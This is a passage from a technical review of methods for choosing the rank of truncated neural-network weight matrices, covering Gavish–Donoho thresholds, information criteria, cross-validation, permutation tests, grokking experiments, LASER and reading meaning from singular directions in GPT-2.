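A synthetic matrix shows how this rule compares with the others. *ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) uses a 500 by 500 example containing a rank-4 signal with singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its noise is correlated, but the calculation can be done by hand if the noise is independent instead. If the noise entries have standard deviation s = 1/√500, the bulk runs from 0 to 2, and by the earlier formula for outliers, a signal singular value x > 1 appears at x + 1/x. The first three appear at 4.25, 3.33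 and 2.5, but the fourth falls at the top of the bulk and can't be distinguished from the noise. The noise accounts for about 500 of the total energy of 530, so a 90% energy threshold keeps about 250 components.

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, choose the cut-off that brings the truncated matrix closest to the hidden signal. Dropping a piece of size x adds x² to the squared error. Keeping it adds 2 + 3/x², because noise has inflated the piece and tilted its directions. The two are equal at x = √3, which appears in the observed matrix at √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3. For an n by n matrix, the rule is therefore to keep singular values above

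(4/√3)√n s ≈ 2.309√n s if s is known, or 2.858 × the median singular value if it is not.

The median works as a measure of noise because a few signal components hardly change it. In the example it is about 0.81, which puts the cut-off near 2.31 and keeps three components.

This cut-off lies above the edge of the bulk, so it drops some pieces that are certainly real. A piece of size 1.5 appears at 2.17, above the bulk, but keeping it adds 3.33 to the error, while dropping it adds 2.25. Gavish and Donoho tabulate different constants for other matrix shapes. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, the cut-off is 1.837 times the median, or about 97s. The piece of size 60s from the earlier example appears at 90s, which is above the edge at 83s but below the cut-off, so the rule drops it.

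Even knowing the true rank would not help here. In the example, keeping the fourth piece adds about 5 to the error, while dropping it adds 1. Minimising squared error is a different task from counting the pieces, and Donoho and colleagues themselves suggest that permutation tests may suit counting better.

The constants assume a low-rank signal in independent noise of equal variance. *ScreeNOT* relaxes the noise assumption. The analyst supplies an upper bound k on the rank. The method sets aside the k largest singular values, extrapolates the noise spectrum from the next ones, and calculates the best cut-off for noise of that shape. In the original example with correlated noise and k = 12, it kept three components, and an exhaustive search confirmed that this was the best choice. The method still assumes that the noise spectrum has a definite upper edge, and it is likely to do badly when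 k is large relative to the matrix.

### AIC, BIC and the number of parameters

Information criteria add a penalty for each parameter to the misfit. For Gaussian noise of known variance,

AIC(r) = (σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + …)/s² + 2r(m + n − r)

BIC(r) = (σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + …)/s² + ln(mn) × r(m + n − r),

and one picks the r with the lowest value. The factors of a rank-r matrix hold r(m + n) numbers, but r² of these are redundant, because multiplying one factor by an invertible r by r matrix and the other by its inverse changes nothing. That leaves r(m + n − r) degrees of freedom. If s is unknown, it should come from the median singular value. The common alternative of replacing the first term with mn times the logarithm of the misfit fails here, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity at full rank.

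AIC adds the r-th component if σᵣ² exceeds 2(m + n − 2r + 1)s². For a square matrix and a small r, this threshold is almost exactly at the edge of the bulk. In the example, the cut-off for the fourth component is 1.99, so AIC keeps three or four components depending on the noise.

BIC's penalty per parameter is ln(250,000) = 12.4 instead of 2, which raises the cut-off to 4.98. The largest singular value is 4.25, so BIC selects rank zero. A piece would need a size of nearly 4.8 for BIC to count it.

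Principal component analysis applies the same ideas to a table of samples by variables, and its theory predicts this kind of failure. Textbooks recommend BIC because it finds the true rank when the number of samples grows and the number of variables stays fixed. When both grow together, *Estimation of the number of principal components in high-dimensional multivariate extremes* (2025) finds that AIC becomes consistent if the signal is strong enough, while BIC tends to underestimate the rank. According to *High dimensional PCA* (2020), the signal must be stronger than detection alone would require. *A generalized information criterion for high-dimensional PCA rank selection* (2020) notes that BIC needs extremely large signal eigenvalues. A weight matrix has thousands of rows and columns, so these results are more relevant to it than the textbook ones.

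BIC's other weakness is that it treats the mn entries as independent samples. Suppose a 500 by 500 matrix is pure noise with the same variance as before, but its columns fall into ten groups of 50, and entries in the same row and group have correlation 0.8. The ten largest singular values then lie between about 5.4 and 7.2, all above the cut-off, so BIC selects ten components even though the matrix contains only noise. There is no reason to expect independent entries in trained weights, since each gradient step changes whole rows and columns together.

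The parameter count is also too low. Truncation searches for the best r directions, and the search itself fits some noise. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *On The Degrees of Freedom of Reduced-rank Estimators in Multivariate Regression*, derive an exact unbiased estimate for Gaussian noise. *Computing the degrees of freedom of rank-regularized estimators and cousins* (2019) treats direct truncation of a matrix as the special case in which the inputs form an identity matrix. For m ≤ n and r < m, the estimate is

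nr + Σ (σₖ² + σₗ²)/(σₖ² − σₗ²),

where the sum pairs every kept σₖ with every dropped σₗ. For singular values 10, 6, 2, 1 and 0.95, it gives 16.5 at rank 2, close to the simple count of 16. At rank 4 it gives 43, compared with a simple count of 24 and only 25 entries in the matrix. The cut there falls between 1 and 0.95, and a tiny change in the data could swap the two components. The exact count thus penalises any cut between nearly equal singular values.

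In a large square matrix with independent noise, a component of size x has about n(2 + 2/x²) degrees of freedom by the exact count, instead of 2n. Using the exact count in AIC moves its cut-off from the edge of the bulk to x = √3, the same as Gavish and Donoho's. Both rules then minimise an estimate of the same squared error.

### Cross-validation on inputs and on entries

Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. For reduced-rank regression, one splits the inputs into groups f and computes

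CV(r) = Σ_f ‖Y_f − C_r^(−f) X_f‖²,

where C_r^(−f) is the rank-r fit to all the other groups. With noisy outputs this error falls and then rises, and the minimum gives the rank. A trained layer's outputs equal WX exactly, so once the sample covers every input direction, the error simply falls to zero at full rank. Held-out inputs can still show how much error each rank leaves, but the analyst has to choose a tolerance. A minimum below full rank can appear if one scores the network's predictions instead of the layer's outputs, as with Staats's filter for networks trained on partly wrong labels.

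The other kind of cross-validation hides entries of W itself. Hiding whole rows doesn't work because, as *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) explains, the only plausible prediction of a hidden row is its projection onto the directions fitted to the other rows. Computing that projection requires the hidden row, and adding directions always brings the projection closer to the row.

Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, hide the entries of W where a set of rows meets a set of columns, then predict them from the rest of the matrix. If W is arranged with the hidden block A at the top left, B to its right, C below it and D in the remaining corner, the prediction of A is B Dₖ⁺ C, where Dₖ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D truncated to rank k. For the rank-one matrix with rows (6, 8) and (3, 4), hiding the 6 gives a prediction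 of 8 × 3/4 = 6. They repeat this for every block and choose the k that minimises the sum of ‖A − B Dₖ⁺ C‖².

Hiding small blocks tends to give too many components, and hiding large ones too few. Hiding half the rows and half the columns worked well in Owen and Perry's simulations. For a large square matrix in independent noise, this keeps pieces with x above about 1.68, slightly below Gavish and Donoho's threshold of √3, so it also gives three components in the example.

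Cross-validation depends on the noise in the hidden entries being unpredictable from the visible ones. With the ten groups of correlated columns, a hidden column has about 25 visible columns from its own group that predict its noise well, so cross-validation counts the groups as signal, as BIC does. Cross-validation can also miss isolated structure. A matrix that is zero except for one large entry has rank one, but the other entries don't predict it, so the method selects rank zero. Owen and Perry regard this as desirable robustness, but in a network a single large weight may be a real connection.

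### Permutation tests

A permutation test, usually called parallel analysis, turns the earlier shuffling check into a rule for choosing the rank. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) sets out the standard version as an algorithm. It centres each column, then shuffles the entries of each column separately and computes the singular values, repeating the shuffle and computation for 19 shuffled matrices in total. It keeps the first component if σ₁ exceeds the largest singular value of every shuffled matrix. It then compares σ₂ with their second-largest singular values, and continues until a component fails. If the real matrix were noise, its σ₁ would be the largest of the 20 one time in 20.

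*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that in certain models parallel analysis consistently selects large components but misses smaller ones. In the synthetic example, parallel analysis keeps three or four components.

A very large component can hide the others, because shuffling scatters its energy without removing it. Suppose the first signal piece has size 40 instead of 4 and spreads evenly over the columns. The total energy rises to about 2,114, and the shuffled matrices have singular values up to 2√(2,114/500) ≈ 4.1. The pieces at 3.33 and 2.5 now fall below that level, though they are unchanged. One remedy is to subtract each component after finding it and then recompute the noise level.

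In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, Jha (2026) argues that the improved versions still suffer from this problem, and that heavy-tailed errors also inflate the shuffled singular values. Jha replaces each entry with its rank order within its column before shuffling, so that no entry can be extreme. This is attractive for weight matrices with a few huge entries. However, the test then counts the components of the matrix of rank orders, which can differ in number from those of the original matrix because the replacement is nonlinear.

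### The same rules on a power-law tail

This variant of the example keeps the three leading singular values, 4.25, 3.33 and 2.5, but replaces the rest with a power law, σₖ ∝ k^(−1/3). The fourth value is 2.27, the tenth is 1.67 and the last is 0.45. The singular directions are random, and the noise level for AIC and BIC is taken from the median. The table shows what each rule selects.

| Rule | Rank 4 plus noise | Power-law tail |
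|---|---|---|
| 90% of energy | about 250 | about 374 |
| Gavish–Donoho | 3 | 10 |
| AIC, simple count | 3 or 4 | 17 |
| BIC, simple count | 0 | 1 |
| Permutation test | 3 or 4 | about 18 |

On the first matrix, three of the rules differ by at most one component, which no method could recover. On the second matrix, the same three rules give answers between 10 and 18. None of these answers is wrong, because the second matrix has no true rank.

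The number of components that the Gavish–Donoho rule keeps for the second matrix depends mostly on the matrix's size. The median of a k^(−1/3) power law falls as the matrix grows, so the rule always keeps about one component in 47. It would count 107 components as signal in a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix with the same tail. Since many trained matrices have spectra that decline without a gap, an analyst should run several rules and treat wide disagreement as evidence against the signal-plus-noise model.

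### Random-matrix thresholds on trained networks

*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, December 2025) compared two ways of setting the noise threshold in real networks. Bulk eigenvalue matching fits the middle 60% of the singular values to the values predicted by the Marchenko–Pastur law. Gaussian broadening smooths the observed singular values into a curve and fits the law's density to that curve. Both methods then set the threshold slightly above the fitted edge to allow for random fluctuation in the largest noise value.

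They trained an MLP, an enlarged version of the small convolutional network LeNet, and AlexNet on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. The table gives the number of singular values above the threshold in some layers, with the matching method first.

| Layer | Singular values | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, first | 1,024 | 51 / 47 | 226 / 260 |
| MLP, second | 512 | 20 / 17 | 95 / 112 |
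| LeNet, fully connected | 500 | 53 / 53 | 138 / 117 |
| AlexNet, third convolutional | 576 | 42 / 39 | 85 / 89 |
| AlexNet, first fully connected | 1,024 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |

The two methods mostly agree on MNIST and differ by up to about 18% on CIFAR-10, where the law fits less well. AlexNet's fully connected layer has ten components, the same as the number of classes, which is consistent with the argument from neural collapse.

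To judge the two thresholds, Nishikawa and colleagues estimated the squared cosine between each kept singular direction and the corresponding direction of the hidden signal, then averaged these estimates, giving larger components more weight. The thresholds scored almost the same. Truncating every layer of the CIFAR-10 LeNet gave 76.3% accuracy with either threshold, and 76.4% when they chose the higher-scoring threshold for each layer. An existing method that learns the ranks reached 72.6% and compressed the network less.

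This is good evidence that the choice between the two fitting methods hardly matters in small networks, but weaker evidence that either method separates signal from noise. Nobody can observe the signal in a trained matrix, so the estimated cosines are only as reliable as the noise model. The experiments also used only plain SGD and architectures for which Thamm and colleagues had already rejected heavy tails. Even in these networks, removing the singular values inside the noise band of one MLP layer lowered MNIST accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%, more than tripling the number of errors, so the band held something the network used.

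### Ranks for a whole network

A threshold that works for one matrix takes no account of errors in the others. Guo and Yu (2025), in *Integrating Independent Layer-Wise Rank Selection with Low-Rank SVD Training for Model Compression*, bound the total for a feed-forward network. If each layer l keeps kₗ components and its nonlinear function stretches differences by at most ρₗ, then truncation changes the output by at most

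(product over layers of ρₗσ₁) × (sum over layers of σ_(kₗ+1)/σ₁) × ‖x‖,

where the singular values are those of each layer. The first factor times ‖x‖ is the largest output the network could produce for an input of that length. If the first discarded value is 2% of the largest one, a single layer contributes at most 2% of this limit, but 32 such layers can contribute 64%. Real errors are usually far below such worst-case bounds. They still build up, as Odema and colleagues measured in Llama-3.2-3B.

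Guo and Yu turn the bound into a method that picks ranks during training. Each layer keeps the components with σₖ/σ₁ ≥ δ, using the same δ for all layers. After each round of training, they use binary search to find the largest δ that changes the training loss by less than a set tolerance. They then truncate the network and continue training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 trained this way had 15.5% of the original parameters and 89.2% accuracy, compared with 20.2% and 88.7% for an earlier low-rank training method.

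The selected ranks depend heavily on how the network was trained. With δ = 0.1, three layers of an ordinary ResNet-20 kept 13 of 16, 29 of 32 and 54 of 64 components. When training included a penalty favouring low rank, each of these layers kept two. The rule is also sensitive to the largest singular value. For singular values 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1, a δ of 0.15 keeps three components, but doubling the first value to 20 reduces this to two.

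*Cuttlefish*, a 2023 method by Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, uses the stable rank instead. Each layer's stable rank changes quickly early in training and then settles, at which point the method factorises most layers and trains only the factors. Using the stable rank directly lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.3 points, so Wang and colleagues multiply it by the ratio of full rank to stable rank at initialisation. For a layer with full rank 512 and an initial stable rank of 200, a later stable rank of 40 becomes 40 × 2.56, or about 102. A VGG-19 network with 9.3% of the original parameters reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.4% for the full network. In both methods the network keeps training after truncation and can adapt to the chosen ranks, so their success does not show that these ranks describe an ordinarily trained network.

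An analyst who reports a single rank should therefore also show a curve of loss against rank, measured by running the network with the truncated weights. A separate curve for each matrix shows which ones can be truncated with little added loss, and a curve with all matrices truncated together shows how the errors combine. The analyst should also state which definition of noise the rule uses and how they estimated the noise level. For a matrix like the second synthetic one, the curve would show whether keeping 10 components rather than 18 changes the network's loss.

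## Testing the approximation inside the running network

The analyst measures the curves of loss against rank by running the network on test data with truncated weights, first one matrix at a time and then all together. Truncating all the matrices together can raise the loss much more than one would expect from the separate results. For example, if two layers compute the same thing, the network may still work when either one is damaged but not when both are.

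Truncation can affect loss and accuracy differently, so it is worth recording both. If truncation lowers the probability that the network gives to a correct answer from 0.99 to 0.51, the answer stays correct, but the loss on it rises from 0.01 to 0.67. If the truncated network is meant to explain the original, it is also worth counting how often the two give the same answer, including the same wrong answer. A truncated network that scores higher than the original is also a poor copy by this measure, because it answers some inputs differently.

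A drop in accuracy after truncation is hard to interpret without a comparison. One comparison is to add a random matrix with the same energy as the discarded components. If truncation does more damage than this random error, the discarded components held something the network relies on. This comparison is fairer than removing the same number of components at random, which usually removes far more energy. For the matrix with singular values 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1, truncation to rank 3 removes an energy of 2, while two components picked at random hold 57 on average.

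Another useful test is to run the network with only the components that the approximation discards. Success shows that these components can perform part of the network's task on their own, but failure is not very informative because hardly any network would work after losing 99% of the energy in its matrices.

The test data should include unfamiliar kinds of input. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares transformers trained on bracket-matching languages and code completion with simplified versions made using tools such as SVD and clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals better on familiar inputs than on inputs that required systematic generalisation. Sometimes only the original generalised, and sometimes the simplified version generalised better. These experiments simplified the networks' representations, not their weights,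 but truncated weights carry the same risk if the analyst chooses the rank using familiar data.

### A recurrent network that needs few components

Modular arithmetic is a convenient test case because small networks can learn it almost perfectly. In addition modulo 113, the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Networks trained on such tasks often memorise the training examples first and only much later start to answer unseen ones correctly, a delay known as grokking.

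Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network reads its input one token at a time and updates an internal state of 256 numbers. Rangamani then truncated the final weights W. The embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix and the matrix that feeds each token into the state needed 12 components each for 100% accuracy. The recurrent matrix, which carries the state from one step to the next, needed 32 out of 256. With only the discarded components, accuracy was 0.885%, or one in 113, the same as guessing.

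The kept components held between 85.4% and 95.5% of what Rangamani calls energy, which is the plain sum of the singular values. Energy as defined here is the sum of their squares, which would give higher shares. For example, if the singular values are 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1, the top two hold 80% of the plain sum but 95.8% of the sum of squares.

The number 12 depends on requiring exactly 100% accuracy and on the order in which truncation removes components. The unembedding matrix's 12 components form six pairs. Removing any one pair left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, and removing two particular pairs left it at 100%, so eight well-chosen components can match the accuracy of the top 12. Removing four pairs cut accuracy to 28.3%, and removing all six reduced it to chance. The pairs are partly redundant, so removing them one at a time makes each seem unnecessary.

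Other training runs also produced low-rank matrices. When Rangamani trained more networks on 30% to 70% of the sums, the three matrices that had needed 12 components in the earlier network needed 12 to 16.

### Transformers that fail a similar test

*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, by Yongzhong Xu, reports a very different result. Xu trained 15 transformers, one for each combination of three model sizes and five strengths of weight decay. Each network learned three tasks modulo 97 at once: x + y, x × y and x² + y². The tasks shared all the attention and MLP layers, and each had its own output head. Final accuracies ranged from about 98% to nearly 100%.

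Xu truncated the change from initialisation, W − W₀, in every attention and MLP matrix at once, and kept the trained embeddings and heads. At rank 50, accuracy was still near chance (about 1%), although the truncated changes reportedly held 88% of the energy. Xu also tried another approximation that keeps a few directions of the path the weights followed during training. The table compares the two approximations at the weakest and strongest weight decay.

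| Parameters | Weight decay | Rank 64 in each matrix | 3 path directions | 5 path directions | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315,427 | 0.1 | 67.3% | 84.5% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| 315,427 | 1.0 | 3.5% | 84.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| 580,387 | 0.1 | 86.9% | 86.3% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| 580,387 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| 2,209,059 | 0.1 | 74.2% | 92.3% | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| 2,209,059 | 1.0 | 8.2% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 98.9% |

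The paper's introduction describes accuracy at rank 64 as chance level, with a mean of about 1%, but the paper's results range from 3.3% to 86.9%, with a mean of 43% over the 15 networks. Rank 64 is half the full rank in the two smaller network sizes and a quarter in the largest. The largest network with weak decay therefore kept three-quarters of its accuracy when only a quarter of its components remained.

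Half the components of a random square matrix would also hold about 88% of its energy. In the two smaller sizes, W − W₀ needed about 51% of its components to hold 90% of its energy and about 80% to hold 99%. A square matrix of pure noise would need 51% and 77%, so the change has almost the spectrum of a random matrix. (The 88% also fits rank 64 better than rank 50, which would keep only about 80% of the energy of a random 128 by 128 matrix.) The retained energy is therefore no evidence of low rank in these networks, and it is unsurprising that keeping most of it did not preserve their function.

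### Differences between the two experiments

The most important difference is probably that Rangamani truncated W, while Xu truncated W − W₀, the change from the initial weights. Xu used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. By the time the smallest model generalised, weight decay had multiplied W₀ by e^(−15.7) at a decay of 0.1 (about 157,000 steps) and by e^(−25) at 1.0 (about 25,000 steps). Even in the fastest run (6,400 steps), the factor was 0.002. Subtracting W₀ therefore put back noise that training had removed.

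Suppose training produced a 128 by 128 matrix W of rank 10. The difference W − W₀ would still have full rank, and truncating it to rank 64 and adding W₀ back would leave roughly a tenth of W₀'s energy in the network. The network could therefore fail this test even though ten components of W reproduce W exactly.

This would also explain why accuracy at rank 64 falls as weight decay rises. Stronger decay usually leaves smaller trained weights, so the same amount of returned noise is larger relative to them. Xu instead concludes that stronger decay makes the computation depend more on the small components. Truncating W itself in the same 15 networks would distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper does not report that test.

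Some evidence suggests that W is more concentrated than the change. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) followed the query matrices of similar transformers through training. In every run that generalised, the two largest singular values started nearly equal, and then one came to dominate. A matrix dominated by one singular value does not have a noise-like spectrum, though its smaller components could still be necessary.

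In the same paper, Xu multiplied the whole change in a two-task network by 0.95 or 1.05, and accuracy fell to between 0.7% and 1.5%. This rescaling preserves the rank of the change and its singular directions, and the error is only 0.25% (0.05²) of the change's energy. Zeroing the smaller half of the entries, which removed 0.7% of the energy, also reduced accuracy to chance. Rank-64 truncation removes about 10%, so a network this fragile would probably fail under truncation whatever its rank. The networks with weak decay in the table must be less fragile, since they kept most of their accuracy at rank 64.

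Training length may matter too. Xu aimed to stop each run once all three tasks had generalised, while Rangamani trained for 20,000 epochs when about 4,000 were enough. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the effective rank of the embedding matrix keeps falling long after a network generalises. In the MLPs that learned modular addition fastest, it fell from about 50 at generalisation to about 7 by the end of training. This took a median of around 18,000 steps, about as long as generalisation itself. The drop was smaller in transformers trained to convergence, where the effective rank at generalisation was 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value.

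Truong also compared two transformers that differed only in layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size. When the network generalised, 87% of the fall in rank was complete without layer normalisation, but only 25% with it. Xu's transformers use layer normalisation, so Xu may have stopped training them before most of the fall in rank took place. The evidence is only suggestive, because Truong's comparison used few seeds and measured embeddings, which Xu did not truncate. It still qualifies the finding by Yunis and colleagues that a transformer's weights become low-rank when it generalises.

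Architecture is probably not the whole explanation, because Yunis and colleagues also used a transformer, and its final weights had low effective rank. That transformer learned only one task, and three tasks may well need more components. But if each task needed 12, as addition did in most of the recurrent network's matrices, three would need 36, fewer than the 50 with which Xu's networks performed at chance.

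Xu truncated 12 or 24 matrices at once and does not report truncating them one at a time. Truncating only the output heads to rank 64 left accuracy above 99%. Rangamani does not say whether the recurrent network's four matrices were truncated together.

### Recovery along the training path

To find the path directions, Xu saved the network's weights at many points in training, wrote each set as one long vector, and subtracted the initial weights. An SVD of this table gives directions in the space of all weights. Projecting the final change onto the first few directions gives the approximation. Two to six directions were enough to reach 95% of the original accuracy on each task, though reaching 99% took more than 30 in some networks. Xu concludes that the learned algorithm is low-rank in the space of learning directions and full-rank within each matrix, and calls this holographic encoding.

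The recovery follows partly from how the method works. The later rows of the table lie close to the final change, and the SVD finds directions that fit the rows well. Using every direction would recover the final weights exactly, assuming the last row is the final network. Even one direction would be enough if it pointed from the initial weights to the final ones.

A random walk shows how much recovery to expect without any learning. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that about 60% of the variance along a long random walk in many dimensions lies in one direction, and about 80% in two. They measured positions from the walk's average. Xu measured from the starting point, and in that case the k-th direction holds a share

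8 / (π²(2k − 1)²)

of both the path's energy and the squared distance from start to end. The first direction has 81% of that distance, the first three 93% and the first five 96%. Five directions would therefore almost reach the end of a path that had no structure at all.

Real training paths are more concentrated than this. In Xu's networks, the first direction explained 90–97% of the path's variance. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) compared the attention weights of single-task networks with a random walk and found the concentration more than five standard deviations higher. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports an excess of more than three standard deviations on two language-like tasks. Training paths therefore have a preferred direction, but weight decay alone could produce much of it. Once the initial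 weights W₀ have decayed, every later point's displacement from the start includes −W₀, so these displacements share a large component.

In that example, the vector that lists −W₀ for every matrix is a single direction in the space of all the weights, yet each −W₀ has full rank. The paradox is only apparent because the number of path directions and the rank of a matrix measure different things, so one can be small while the other is large.

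The path directions and the truncation being compared also have very different errors. In the two-task networks of *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, the directions needed for 90% accuracy held 99.2% to 99.9% of the path's variance, while rank-64 truncation keeps about 90% of the energy. A fairer test would compare approximations with equal error and compute the directions without the last part of the path.

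The path also does not give a compact description of the network. Each direction is a full set of weights, so five directions for the smallest model take about 1.6 million numbers, five times as many as the model itself. Xu's claim that the description is dramatically compact is true only if one counts the five coefficients and ignores the directions.

Xu also tried to compress the matrices jointly by flattening each one into a row of a single table and truncating that table. Keeping half the components gave accuracies of 1% to 11%. This is weak evidence for holographic encoding, because entries in the same position of a query matrix and an MLP matrix have no particular relation, so there was little reason to expect the rows to be combinations of one another.

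### Removing small components from language models

Truncation can improve a language model's answers. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced LASER, a method that truncates one matrix at a time and searches for the layer, matrix type and rank that help most. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, truncation in a single layer raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.3% to 24.1% without retraining.

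The largest gains came from truncating MLP matrices in later layers. Truncating them in early layers did harm, and attention matrices could lose many components with little effect either way. When the model answered a question correctly after some truncation, it continued to do so as Sharma and colleagues truncated further. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, even though a search over many options favours lucky results.

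Truncating the MLP input matrices made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting text from its training data. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0, a loss increase of ln(5.0/4.8), or 0.04 per token. The removed components therefore helped predict ordinary text, even though they interfered with factual answers.

To see what the small components contributed, Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only those components left in the matrix. The model tended to answer with common words such as "the" and "of", or with a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the large and small components give conflicting answers, and that the full model's output is a kind of average that is often wrong. This fits their finding that truncation mostly helped with facts that were rare in the training data. It also fits the rise in perplexity,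 because a common word is often a good guess in running text.

Staats and colleagues tested small components more systematically. They sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups and removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type in Pythia. For every type, removing the largest tenth raised perplexity most. In the query, key and value matrices, removing groups of smaller values did steadily less damage. But in the MLP's up and down matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle groups. The spectra of these matrices had outliers at the low end, so the comparison with random matrices had correctly identified components that the network uses.

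A further experiment tested the effect of fine-tuning, using BERT and a dataset of yes/no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning kept accuracy within the variation between five seeds, but removing the smallest tenth after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. Removing the largest tenth was very harmful in either order.

Staats and colleagues use this to reconcile LASER with a 2022 study by Hsu and colleagues, which had found small singular values essential. Hsu and colleagues compressed models after fine-tuning, while LASER truncates models that have had no task-specific fine-tuning. If much of what a model learns during fine-tuning is stored in the small components, removing them would do harm only after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues add that pruning an aligned model might undo its alignment, but they did not test this.

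The experiment supports this explanation less strongly than it seems to, because reversing the order also changes whether fine-tuning can repair the damage from removing components. It can do so only if the removal comes first. A third condition, with a second round of fine-tuning after the removal, would show how much of the difference comes from repair. The Pythia results also count against the explanation, since small components mattered there without any fine-tuning.

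Much of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. Removing small components raised perplexity in both GPT-J and Pythia, so the studies agree on the loss. LASER improved factual accuracy by truncating in one well-chosen place, whereas Staats and colleagues removed the same group of components from many matrices at once. Fine-tuning could still make small components more important, but it isn't needed to explain why LASER helped.

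### Time series and text

The data a network learns from can determine whether it still works after truncation. Yu and colleagues truncated the attention matrices of Chronos, a time-series model, and of a T5 language model with the same size and architecture, without retraining either. The table shows each truncated model's loss relative to its original, and the overlap between the ten highest-ranked outputs of the original and truncated versions (shared outputs divided by all distinct outputs in the two lists).

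| Size of attention matrices | Chronos loss | Chronos overlap | T5 loss | T5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.5% | 1.007 | 0.999 | 1.085 | 0.871 |
| 56.9% | 1.003 | 0.997 | 1.290 | 0.730 |
| 39.3% | 1.009 | 0.979 | 1.544 | 0.568 |
| 23.7% | 1.053 | 0.883 | 1.652 | 0.345 |
| 15.1% | 1.991 | 0.717 | 2.530 | 0.301 |

When Chronos was compressed to 23.7% of its original size, its loss rose by 5% on familiar kinds of data and 3% on unfamiliar datasets. T5's loss rose by 65%. The original and compressed versions of T5 shared about five of their top ten tokens (an overlap of 0.345), while the two versions of Chronos shared more than nine of their top ten outputs. Chronos also deteriorated quickly below about 20% of its original size.

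The overlap is useful alongside the loss because it can reveal differences between the truncated and original models that the loss does not. At 39.3%, Chronos's loss had barely changed, but its overlap had already fallen to 0.979.

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the low rank of time-series inputs. Their theorem shows that low-rank attention matrices are enough for such inputs, but not that training will find them. To check whether it does, they pretrained versions of Chronos, each with input vectors of a different fixed rank between 1 and 32. The numerical rank of the trained attention matrices (the number of singular values above a set fraction of the largest) rose with the rank of the inputs. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is good evidence that the rank of the inputs affects the rank of the attention matrices.

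As Chronos models became wider, the numerical rank of their query matrices stayed low, so a larger share of the matrices' components could be removed. In T5, the rank grew almost in proportion to the width, so the query matrices of wider models were not proportionally easier to compress.

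## Reading meaning from singular directions

Running a truncated network shows how many components it needs, but not what any of them does. In 2022, Millidge and Black at Conjecture proposed a fast way to identify what components do in language models, using only the weights.

A singular direction in the residual stream has as many entries as a token's embedding, so the unembedding matrix, which normally scores the possible next tokens, can score the direction too. Millidge and Black took the SVD of a matrix, projected each direction onto the vocabulary in this way and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. They used the write directions of the MLP down matrix and of each head's output-value product, and the read directions of the MLP up matrix. Each token's score is the dot product of the direction and the token's unembedding vector. If a direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the unembedding vectors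 for "fire", "flame" and "ice" are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, −1), the scores are 2.2, 2.0 and −2.2.

In one head of GPT-2 Medium, separate singular directions gave lists of tokens about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so the lowest-scoring tokens matter as much as the highest. In another head, one direction had words for fire at one end and ice at the other. The method did not work on query-key products, perhaps because these products often match tokens by position or grammar instead of topic. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the same decomposition to the output-value products of CLIP, though it calls the read directions "left" singular vectors because it treats activations as rows.

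### How often the tokens share a theme

Millidge and Black estimated that 70 to 80% of the top 50 directions in the later blocks of GPT-2 were highly interpretable. To measure this, they hand-labelled the top 40 read directions of the up matrix in all 24 blocks of GPT-2 Medium, 960 in total, at about three a minute. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected token lists that clearly mixed two themes. The interpretable share rose with depth. The top tokens for the first direction were usually just very common words. Brown reports something similar for the image classifier VGG-16, where the top direction tended to respond to a fur-like texture common to many classes.

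They then had GPT-3 propose a theme for the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check each answer. The share that passed often rose from 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in later ones. The hand labels became less favourable for directions with smaller singular values, but GPT-3's did not. GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and there were no correct labels to check it against. Neither count covered 50 directions, so the headline figure is a rough estimate.

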